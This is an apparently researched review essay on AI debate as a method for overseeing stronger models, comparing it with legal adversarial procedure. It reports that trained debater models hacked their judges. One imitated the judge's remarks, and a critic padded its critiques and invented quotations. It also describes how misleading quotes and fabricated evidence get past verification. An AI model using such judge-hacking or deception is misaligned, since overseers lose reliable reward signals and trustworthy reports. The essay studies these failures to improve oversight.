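Training doesn't seem to stop experts from favouring the side that hires them. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes how Murrie and colleagues (2013) gave 118 forensic experts two days of instruction and then hired them to assess sexually violent offenders. The experts thought they were reviewing many files, but all of them received the same four. Half met a lawyer who seemed to represent the prosecution, and half met one who seemed to represent the defence. Scores on two scales that courts widely use differed significantly between the groups, in the direction that favoured the side each expert thought was paying.

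Adversarial roles also bias the advocates themselves. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to a side in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes their predictions were substantially biased towards that side, and an attempt to correct the bias did not remove it. Simon and Melnikoff (2024), in *Zeal Spillovers*, found in a simulation that the effect extends beyond the contest itself, as lay people in an adversarial role also made skewed decisions about whether to indict a suspect and about plea negotiations. A review article, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), concludes that such roles distort how people interpret evidence as well as what they believe.

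One advantage of debating about a fixed text, such as a short story or a contract, is that a partisan reader can't change it. The advantage disappears if a debater can question a person or another model and report the answers. In that case, both debaters should work from one set of answers to neutrally worded questions. The results on advocates also give designers some reason to ask a fresh copy of the model, rather than a debater that has already argued for a side, how likely that side is to be right. However, experiments on law students can't show whether AI models are affected in the same way.

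### Getting at facts that one side wants hidden

In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek measured the accuracy of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. One party, "Mr. Right", should have won, and the other, "Mr. Wrong", held information that discredited his own case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the whole inquiry and a referee only listened before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

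According to *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022), the better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the discrediting information, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and was more accurate. When Mr. Right had a clue about its content, the adversarial procedure revealed more and was more accurate. Presumably an opponent has an advantage over the referee only when he has some idea what to ask about.

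Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, examined cases in which the decisive fact was never revealed. Guerra and colleagues report that inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases, although Shin's theory predicts an advantage for adversarial procedure because an arbitrator can learn from either side's failure to produce proof. Adversarial referees tended to split the disputed sum equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted. The equivalent for a debate judge would be to give both answers a probability near 50%.

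*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) came closer to the set-up of AI debate. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each maths problem, gaining 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if wrong. Before each problem, the experimenters chose two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money for each participant who answered correctly, and the other for each who answered incorrectly. The participants knew this, but not which expert was which.

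Participants did better than a control group that had no advice, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. The improvement came from problems where both experts told the truth, because participants assumed that experts who agreed must be right. This shortcut doesn't help when a protocol assigns the debaters opposite answers.

In another version, each expert had three opportunities to give reasons or rebut the other's, and participants then read a transcript. The experts always disagreed and were no more truthful than before, yet participants did even better than when they saw only the experts' answers. This is good evidence that an exchange of reasons can help a less informed judge. But the control group had no adviser, so the experiment can't show that two opposed experts are better than one. Participants could also check some of the reasoning themselves, since the problems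 came from a school-level test. Boudreau and McCubbins also found that penalties for lying and the threat of verification often led to more truthful statements and better decisions.

Guerra and colleagues' own experiment is mainly about the cost of litigation. A defendant chooses whether to take care to avoid harming the plaintiff. If harm occurs and the two don't settle, each spends money on the trial. The bigger spender wins, but the party in the right gets a head start, which represents the judge's own investigation. With damages of $100 and no head start, the theory predicts that the parties will spend $100 in total and that the party in the right will win half the time. A $20 head start reduces predicted spending to $80 but raises that party's chance of winning to only 52%. In the laboratory, a more inquisitorial system reduced spending and careful defendants won more often, but fewer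 cases settled. The gain in accuracy is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the judge's investigation always favours the party in the right.

### Whether people think the procedure is fair

Thibaut and Walker's research programme also studied which procedure people preferred. In one study that Diamond and Zeisel describe, students took part in a simulated trial for business espionage, some believing they were guilty and others that they were innocent. Participants and observers both favoured the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversarial presentation, even though France and Germany don't use it.

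Another study looked at what people liked about adversarial procedure. Participants were more satisfied if there were two lawyers instead of one, if their lawyer was on their side, and if they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Each feature increased their satisfaction by about the same amount. For observers, only having two lawyers made a difference.

Courts have good reasons to care how participants perceive a procedure. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only if it considers those perceptions. But none of these studies tested whether the procedure people preferred was more accurate. People who read AI debates are in the position of the observers, who were happier simply because there were two lawyers. A judge's report that a debate felt fair or balanced is therefore not evidence that it led the judge to the right answer.

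### What a debate designer can infer

Nearly all the decision-makers in these experiments were students, and their cases were short enough for them to understand. The experiments are therefore better evidence that adversarial presentation protects judges from a one-sided impression than that it lets them supervise experts whose work they can't understand.

Even the protection against bias needs careful testing. In the 1972 experiment, a procedure that made everyone less certain would have looked like a success. A designer should include questions on which the judge's first impression is right as well as ones on which it is wrong, and report separately how often debate corrects a mistaken judge and how often it leads a correct one to a wrong answer.

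Block and colleagues' experiment suggests checking what the honest debater can find out before relying on that debater to expose the dishonest one. If only the dishonest debater can open the relevant files, an honest opponent may add little, and the designer would do better to let the judge inspect the files or question the dishonest debater.

A designer worried about a distorted mix of evidence might add a neutral model that shows the judge a representative sample of the source. Lind and colleagues' results suggest adding this model to the two debaters rather than replacing one of them with it. When one partisan faced one neutral lawyer, the evidence always tilted towards the partisan's side, including when three-quarters of the facts already favoured that side.

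## Experiments comparing two AI debaters with a single AI adviser

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers compare how often judges are right after a debate and after a consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser. The result depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the adviser and on whether the judge can see the material in dispute.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

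Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions in one or two turns and found that the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, which the judge could extend or stop. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

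Judges also had to say how sure they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, while one who gave the right answer only 5% would score below −4. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they questioned a human adviser. Judges in consultancies were usually right, but confident mistakes and extra rounds pulled their average below the −1 they would have scored by answering 50–50 immediately.

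When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer had a detectable advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes.

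Michael and colleagues then read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong, sometimes with several tags for one session. These were the main problems:

| Problem | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
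| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Honest side said something false and the judge learned of it | 4% | 8% |

Each format produced only about 25 mistakes, so 8% is two sessions. Still, the pattern gives some reason for optimism about debate, because better debaters should leave out less of the evidence for the right answer, while better advisers should hide more of the evidence against the wrong one. But better dishonest debaters might cancel out the first effect, and the participants may not have found the best dishonest strategies.

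*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for two AI debaters over a single adviser. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 150 words, and the single adviser wrote three of up to 300, so the judge read about the same amount in both setups. Software marked genuine quotes. To make the speakers more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 versions of each speech and used a second model to pick the most convincing one. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with a single adviser. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser.

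The 54% is close to the 50% that a judge who always agreed with the adviser would score, since the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that Khan's model judge agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time. Much of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the model judge agreeing too readily with a single adviser. The human judges agreed less readily, and their gap was 10 points, the same as in the earlier experiment with human debaters.

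Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters to see which persuaded the judge most often. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This matters for training because a developer can measure how often a debater wins without knowing the right answers. However, the models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the dishonest side.

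### What changes when the judge sees the same material

Hiding a story from the judge makes the debaters experts only in an odd sense, because the judge could match their knowledge by reading it. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran debates in 2024 on nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

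Debate beat consultancy across all these kinds of question. But the researchers also asked the judges to answer alone, and debate rarely improved on that for text-only problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. One mid-strength judge did slightly better with debate, and another showed no significant difference. The weakest and strongest judges did better alone, and the strongest was the same model as the debaters. On questions about a text, giving the judge the text worked better than any debate about it.

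If judges do better with two debaters than with a single adviser, that is weak evidence for debate, because the second debater may only be undoing the harm done by an adviser told to mislead. A designer should also test how well judges do without AI help.

Letting the adviser choose which answer to defend would be more realistic. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the sessions where the adviser's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. On questions about a text, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would usually be right. Judges were more accurate on these questions with such an adviser than in a debate where one side had chosen its answer in the same way.

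When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often with debate than with a single adviser. Debate also led them to reject some correct answers. Someone who wants a single answer from a mostly reliable model might reasonably prefer the adviser. Accepted errors are a greater concern for a developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards, because training would reinforce them.

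### Critics who are free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests newer models under still more generous conditions. A "proposer" solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with the solution and explains why. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither condition requires a model to defend an answer it thinks is false.

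A judge who accepts every solution can still have high accuracy, so the main measure is macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of solutions labeled "correct" that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge labels "correct". Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If the proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge who accepts every solution is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

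The critic helped in three of five model pairings. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
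| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so some of it came from the wording.

Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, for instance by supplying an input on which a program fails. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were absent together,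 five pairings can't show which matters more. The critic's advantage is easy to test in advance by giving the critic and the judge the same solved problems separately.

In June 2026 the same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added maths problems. Their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports significant gains in plain accuracy, of 2.5 to 10.9 points, in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But in maths, the measured benefit of debate depended heavily on what it was compared with. The larger Qwen judge had a macro-F1 of 0.54 after hearing the proposer defend its solution, 0.64 after seeing the bare solution, and 0.69 after a debate. About two-thirds of debate's apparent benefit over hearing the proposer alone therefore came from avoiding the harm done by one-sided advocacy. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 both with the bare solution and with a debate.

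Elasky and colleagues also suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. On the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics are wrong more often on hard problems, which explains some of the drop. The suspicion is also hard to reconcile with the finding that this judge nearly always checked for itself, unless it worked through the problem and then deferred to the critic anyway.

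A commenter on the June results objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is just part of a "scaffolded grader", and that supervision needs to be tested with real adversaries. The objection is fair. These critics had no reward for persuading anyone, so we can't tell from the results whether critics rewarded for winning would be as useful.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 because many people already hold views on them, whereas readers of a science-fiction story usually start with no view about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged a series of claims before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which played either two debaters or one adviser and had scientific sources to cite.

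Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the ten-point difference in final accuracy therefore came from debate improving on the judges' initial opinions, rather than from consultancy making them worse.

Debate mainly helped people with mainstream beliefs, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. When mainstream participants started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, they were still right only 39.5% of the time afterwards. Across all their sessions, they moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

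Having an opposing debater seems to have done more to keep these judges from being misled than to correct those who were already wrong. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and a single adviser in how often a wrong judge switched to the right answer, regardless of the judge's initial confidence. For a designer who mainly wants to correct entrenched errors, debate is likely to help less than the overall figure suggests.

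### Training debaters to win

Researchers did not train models to win debates in any of the experiments described so far. Debate was originally intended as a training method, and training can bring out strategies that prompting does not.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers continued the debate from each version, recorded the judge's final confidence in the model's side, and trained the model to prefer the version that led to higher confidence. This training did not use the correct answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts, partly to correct its tendency to agree with advisers.

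The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Advisers trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. The advisers quoted less and repeated themselves: 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches came from their first.

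Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing two sides from the effect of the sides answering each other. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right

- 68% of the time with one adviser,
- 72% with two advisers judged separately and the results averaged,
- 75% with both advisers in one transcript, neither having seen the other's case, and
- 77% in a debate.

Having a case for each answer thus accounted for seven of debate's nine-point advantage over a single adviser. The replies accounted for at most two points, and Arnesen and colleagues think even these may reflect what debaters learn by training against an opponent. Debates without replies were just as accurate.

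Other experiments also found that later rounds of debate had little effect. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, verdicts with and without later speeches matched at least 94% of the time on the pairings where the critic helped. These results fit poorly with the original theory, in which a lie fails because the opponent refutes it. They fit better with Brenner and colleagues' finding that people judge one-sided evidence more fairly once something makes them think about the other side. However, these debaters may have been bad at refutation, or the questions may rarely have needed it.

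### An opponent as a defence against judge hacking

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training experiment so far. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains one model on scores from another. The model in training tends to learn to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking.

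In their game, Alice solves a competition-style maths problem and Bob writes a critique of her solution. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learns both roles. A smaller model with fixed weights reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes for Alice would give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Nobody assigns Alice an answer, so she can always argue for the one she believes.

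For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge. They also trained her on verified rewards, where software compares her answer with the known correct answer. The verified rewards give a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

When Alice trains alone, a trick that gets wrong answers accepted increases her reward, but when Bob is present, he gets more reward if he can expose it. The results support this. Training alone, Alice started inserting remarks written as if by the judge or Bob, and she did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, she learned more slowly, but her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

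Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with verified rewards, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between Alice alone and verified rewards. The two-point gain is small, and the comparison overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues regard the lasting plateau as the more useful result, and they are probably right, because on tasks where nobody knows the answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

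To follow the judge's performance, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, the judge's coefficient is 0.69. If Alice becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.40. Alice's reward, the share of her answers that the judge accepts, rises from 0.69 to 0.89 although her answers are no better. In the experiment, the judge's coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer with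 debate.

An extra turn for Alice to answer Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge deteriorated even with Bob present. Alice's replies slowed this decline and brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

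The evidence is less clear on how much Bob himself needs to learn. Using a critic that had not trained alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic, which Kenton and colleagues take to show that training both is essential. But they also cite a separate experiment that approximated training by choosing the best of many attempts, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

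### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob can earn his reward, 1 − r, by exposing a mistake or by talking the judge out of a correct answer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he did the latter. His critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post about the same experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed. That makes sense, because if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on how good her solutions are.

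The remedy was to limit Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deduct reward in proportion to any excess, while leaving the length of his private reasoning unlimited. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that blocks padding can also block the best objection. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be the default result of debate training unless the designer restricts the players in some way.

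Even with the limits, Bob's critiques were not always honest. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to announce fatal flaws. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations. Under one version of his instructions, he was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and under another he was supposed to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both because the reward was the same.

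Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies, because they plan to deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who may lie if this tests Alice's answer harder. The comparison is inexact, since a real defence lawyer may not knowingly state falsehoods. Their approach also means that their success is evidence about Alice's answers, but little evidence about whether a person could rely on what the debaters say.

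As an alternative, the researchers tried rewarding Bob for the truth, using known answers and an Alice who no longer changed. Bob learned to classify her solutions fairly well when that was his only task, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade to give him a useful signal. A better incentive for the critic may therefore achieve little unless the judge responds to good arguments.

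Another team ran a similar game with a Qwen model at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Accuracy can rise even as judge hacking worsens, as long as correct solutions still get slightly more votes than incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues attribute the result to easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, so the other team had to restrict the model's private reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different models and training methods.

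### Why the figures are hard to compare

These protocols' percentages measure different things, so ranking the protocols by them would be a mistake. In the QuALITY experiments, accuracy is how often the judge picks the right one of two answers, and researchers always assign one debater the wrong answer. In the 2026 training experiment, it is how often Alice solves a maths problem, which can improve while the judge gets worse. A designer should report both measures, along with the judge's accuracy with no help and when given only the answer.

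None of these studies reports what share of the debaters' statements were false, or whether training changed it. Michael and colleagues counted sessions in which the honest side got caught in a falsehood, but only among those that ended in a wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues describe Bob's inventions from reading transcripts and give no rate. Verdicts could therefore become more accurate while both debaters lie more often, and the published accuracy figures would not show it.

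Researchers could measure this fairly easily where statements can be checked against a text or a calculation. They could take a random sample of factual statements from before and after training, check each one, and report the results separately for the honest and dishonest debaters. Counting only the lies that the opponent exposes would not be enough, since fewer exposed lies could mean that the debaters had become more honest or just harder to catch.

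## Verifying quotations and other evidence

A judge who can't read the source depends on the debaters to show the parts that matter. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues let a debater reveal a small region of an enormous photograph, or part of a web page when the question concerns the whole internet. But they added that debate works only if what the debater reveals cannot itself be a lie. If Alice lies about a real web page, Bob can show the judge the page. But if she can invent a page, Bob can invent another that contradicts it, and the judge has no good reason to prefer either.

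"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two agents disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier that saw nothing else. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them, so they couldn't fabricate evidence. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

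### How courts authenticate an exhibit

In court, a party who offers an exhibit must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the exhibit is genuine. If a plaintiff offers a letter as the defendant's, a witness can testify to seeing the defendant write it, a friend can identify the handwriting, or an expert can compare it with a known sample.

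The threshold for authenticating a letter is low. The trial judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jury may still decide that it is a forgery. Authentication also doesn't establish that the contents are true, since a genuine letter can contain lies.

Some exhibits need no witness to show they are genuine, because forgery is unlikely or easy to discover. Rule 902, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), lists these exhibits, such as sealed public documents, certified copies of public records, and newspapers. Since December 2017 the list has included copies of digital files that a qualified person certifies as identical to the original. That person usually checks the match by comparing hash values, short codes that a computer calculates from each file's contents.

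Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains. A witness generally can't tell the jury what a contract says, because one misremembered word may change its meaning. But courts usually accept a photocopy unless there is a real dispute about the original or using the copy would be unfair.

### How software verifies a quotation

Khan and colleagues built a tool that compares each quote with the source itself. It works in four steps:

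1. The debater puts tags around any passage it quotes from the story.
2. Software removes the punctuation and capital letters from both the quote and the story, then searches the story for the same run of words.
3. If the software finds a match, it marks the quote as verified. If not, it marks the quote as unverified. It doesn't check quotes that the debater left untagged.
4. The judge reads the marked transcript, under instructions to trust only verified quotes. Human judges saw verified quotes highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

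Requiring an exact match is stricter than Rule 901, but failing the test has milder consequences. A court keeps an unauthenticated exhibit from the jury, whereas the judges in Khan's study still saw the quotes that failed, with a warning.

Khan and colleagues tested whether model judges took account of quote verification by taking finished debates and changing one side's verified quotes to unverified. Under their early instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same, so the judge evidently treated both kinds of quotes as equally credible. The researchers then explained the marks more fully and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. With these instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes lost their verified marks and low when the honest debater's did. Judges still sometimes accepted unverified quotes.

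Deleting failed quotes would be safer than relying on the judge to discount them. But the experiment also shows that an obedient judge will turn against an honest debater whose quotes the software rejects. One mistyped word is enough for the software to reject a quote, and so is an ellipsis, because the words on either side of it are not adjacent in the story. The software could return failed quotes to the debater for correction before the judge sees anything. This would also give a dishonest debater more attempts, but invented quotes would still fail.

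### How much quotations help

Khan and colleagues also compared debates that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and the judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments only than with both, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotes only. The pattern was the same in consultancy.

The debaters' own prose therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept it because people find it more natural to read. A designer who cares only about the verdict might reasonably drop the prose for questions that a few short passages can settle, but many questions need someone to explain how the passages fit together.

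Michael and colleagues limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn, so two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. In consultancies, the lone adviser had twice the allowance to keep the total equal. Revealing a whole story would have taken about 55 rounds. The limit and the judge's penalty for extra rounds kept debaters from showing the judge the whole story. Judges in debates saw 61% as much quoted text as judges in consultancies but were right more often. The screen also listed the quotes in story order, which makes it harder for a debater to mislead the judge about the sequence of events.

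Verification can't help an honest debater who picks the wrong passages. Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest side had chosen its quotes poorly, often missing one that clearly proved its case. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% the text only implied it. Some debates had more than one of these problems. Better debaters should choose better quotes, but they can do little when the story never states the answer.

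### A genuine quotation that misleads

Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. That makes a misleading quote with a verified mark especially dangerous. Suppose the question is whether Mara sabotaged her ship, and the story contains this passage:

> Mara put down the wrench. "I cut the fuel line," she said, "is what you want me to say. I was asleep when the engine stopped, and Dell saw me."

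A dishonest debater can quote Mara, a character in the story, as saying "I cut the fuel line." The software marks the quote as verified because every word appears in the story in that order, but the judge sees a confession when Mara was actually denying the charge.

Ignoring punctuation creates another loophole. If another character asks, "You cut the fuel line?", a debater can replace the question mark with a full stop and the quote still passes. Comparing punctuation too would prevent this, but it would reject more honest quotes and wouldn't affect the false confession.

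Courts handle such cases through the rule of completeness. When one party introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the opponent require any other part that in fairness belongs with it to be introduced at the same time. The Supreme Court of the United States (2023) adopted an amended version of the rule that took effect that December.

Before the amendment, some federal courts let a party who had misled the jury block the correction as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops parties from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true. The committee that drafted the amendment thought that a party who quotes misleadingly forfeits this objection, because "a misleading presentation cannot stand unrebutted". The amendment also covers spoken statements that nobody recorded.

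In the debate about Mara, the honest debater would invoke the rule. The software would then print the next seven words, "is what you want me to say", directly after the quote, so the judge would never see the false confession on its own.

A completeness rule could help even though an opponent can already reply by quoting the words trimmed from a quotation. In Khan's debates, both sides wrote each round simultaneously, so nobody could answer a misleading quote in the last round. A reply also uses up the honest debater's quotation allowance. The rule could instead count the extra characters against the allowance of whoever trimmed the passage, which would make trimming less attractive.

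The rule needs limits, because an opponent could use it to attach irrelevant text. Courts leave those limits to the trial judge. A simpler approach for AI debate would be to automatically show a sentence or two on either side of every quote. This needs no ruling and would work in consultancy, where there is no opponent to object. But it lengthens the transcript and would miss a retraction ten pages later. Rule 106 also covers other statements that in fairness belong with the first, so it could bring in the retraction, but only if the opponent knows about it. Whether a debater should have to volunteer such passages is a question about disclosure duties.

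### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Exact matching cannot check a paraphrase such as "Mara admitted the sabotage". A designer could use another language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. A good checker would reject this paraphrase and might also detect that the trimmed quote misrepresents the conversation.

Unlike exact matching, this kind of checking makes mistakes that debaters can exploit. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one unsupported claim in ten. A debater who drafts 16 versions of a speech, as Khan's debaters did, has an 81% chance of getting at least one version accepted, if the errors are independent. The real chance would probably be lower, because a checker that rejects one version of a claim is likely to reject similar ones. But training the debaters against the checker could raise that chance.

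A developer should measure the checker's error rate both on ordinary claims and on claims that debaters have selected to get past it, and should tell the judge the result. The drafters of the 2023 amendments similarly recommended that, where possible, the trial judge receive an estimate of the error rate of a forensic expert's method.

### Fabricated sources

A verified mark shows only that a quotation matches its source. In the experiments with short stories, the researchers supplied the text, so nobody could have forged it for the debate. If debaters may cite any web page, a dishonest debater can quote a fabricated page, and the quotation will still match. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI tools invented, though an opponent can at least look for those cases in the official reports.

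In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how fabricated evidence affects language models. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, a third of them obvious falsehoods ("easy") and a third subtle distortions ("hard"). One copy of GPT-4.1 then drafted supporting evidence, such as expert statements or leaked reports. A second copy looked for anything implausible, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove it. Seven models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

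The fabricated evidence raised belief in the false claims by an average of 93%. GPT-5's average ratings were:

| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Fabricated by an earlier method | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Fabricated, one round of rewriting | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Fabricated, three rounds of rewriting | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

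The evidence from the earlier method had little effect, and even made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims. It was the rewriting that made the evidence persuasive. This is a bad sign for debate, because training a debater to persuade a judge is a long process of rewriting whatever the judge finds implausible.

A debate judge might do better than these models, which rated claims with no opponent to dispute the evidence and no marks to show where it came from. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, and it is reasonable to believe an unfamiliar claim more after reading apparently sound evidence for it, so the models were not especially easy to fool. A careful forgery can look genuine, and a judge who has only the document can't reliably detect it.

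To counter this effect, Wan and colleagues use a second model that reads the evidence first and warns of any intent to deceive. The warnings consistently reduced the effect. They may be less useful in debate, where the judge already knows that both sides are trying to win and needs to know which side's evidence is real.

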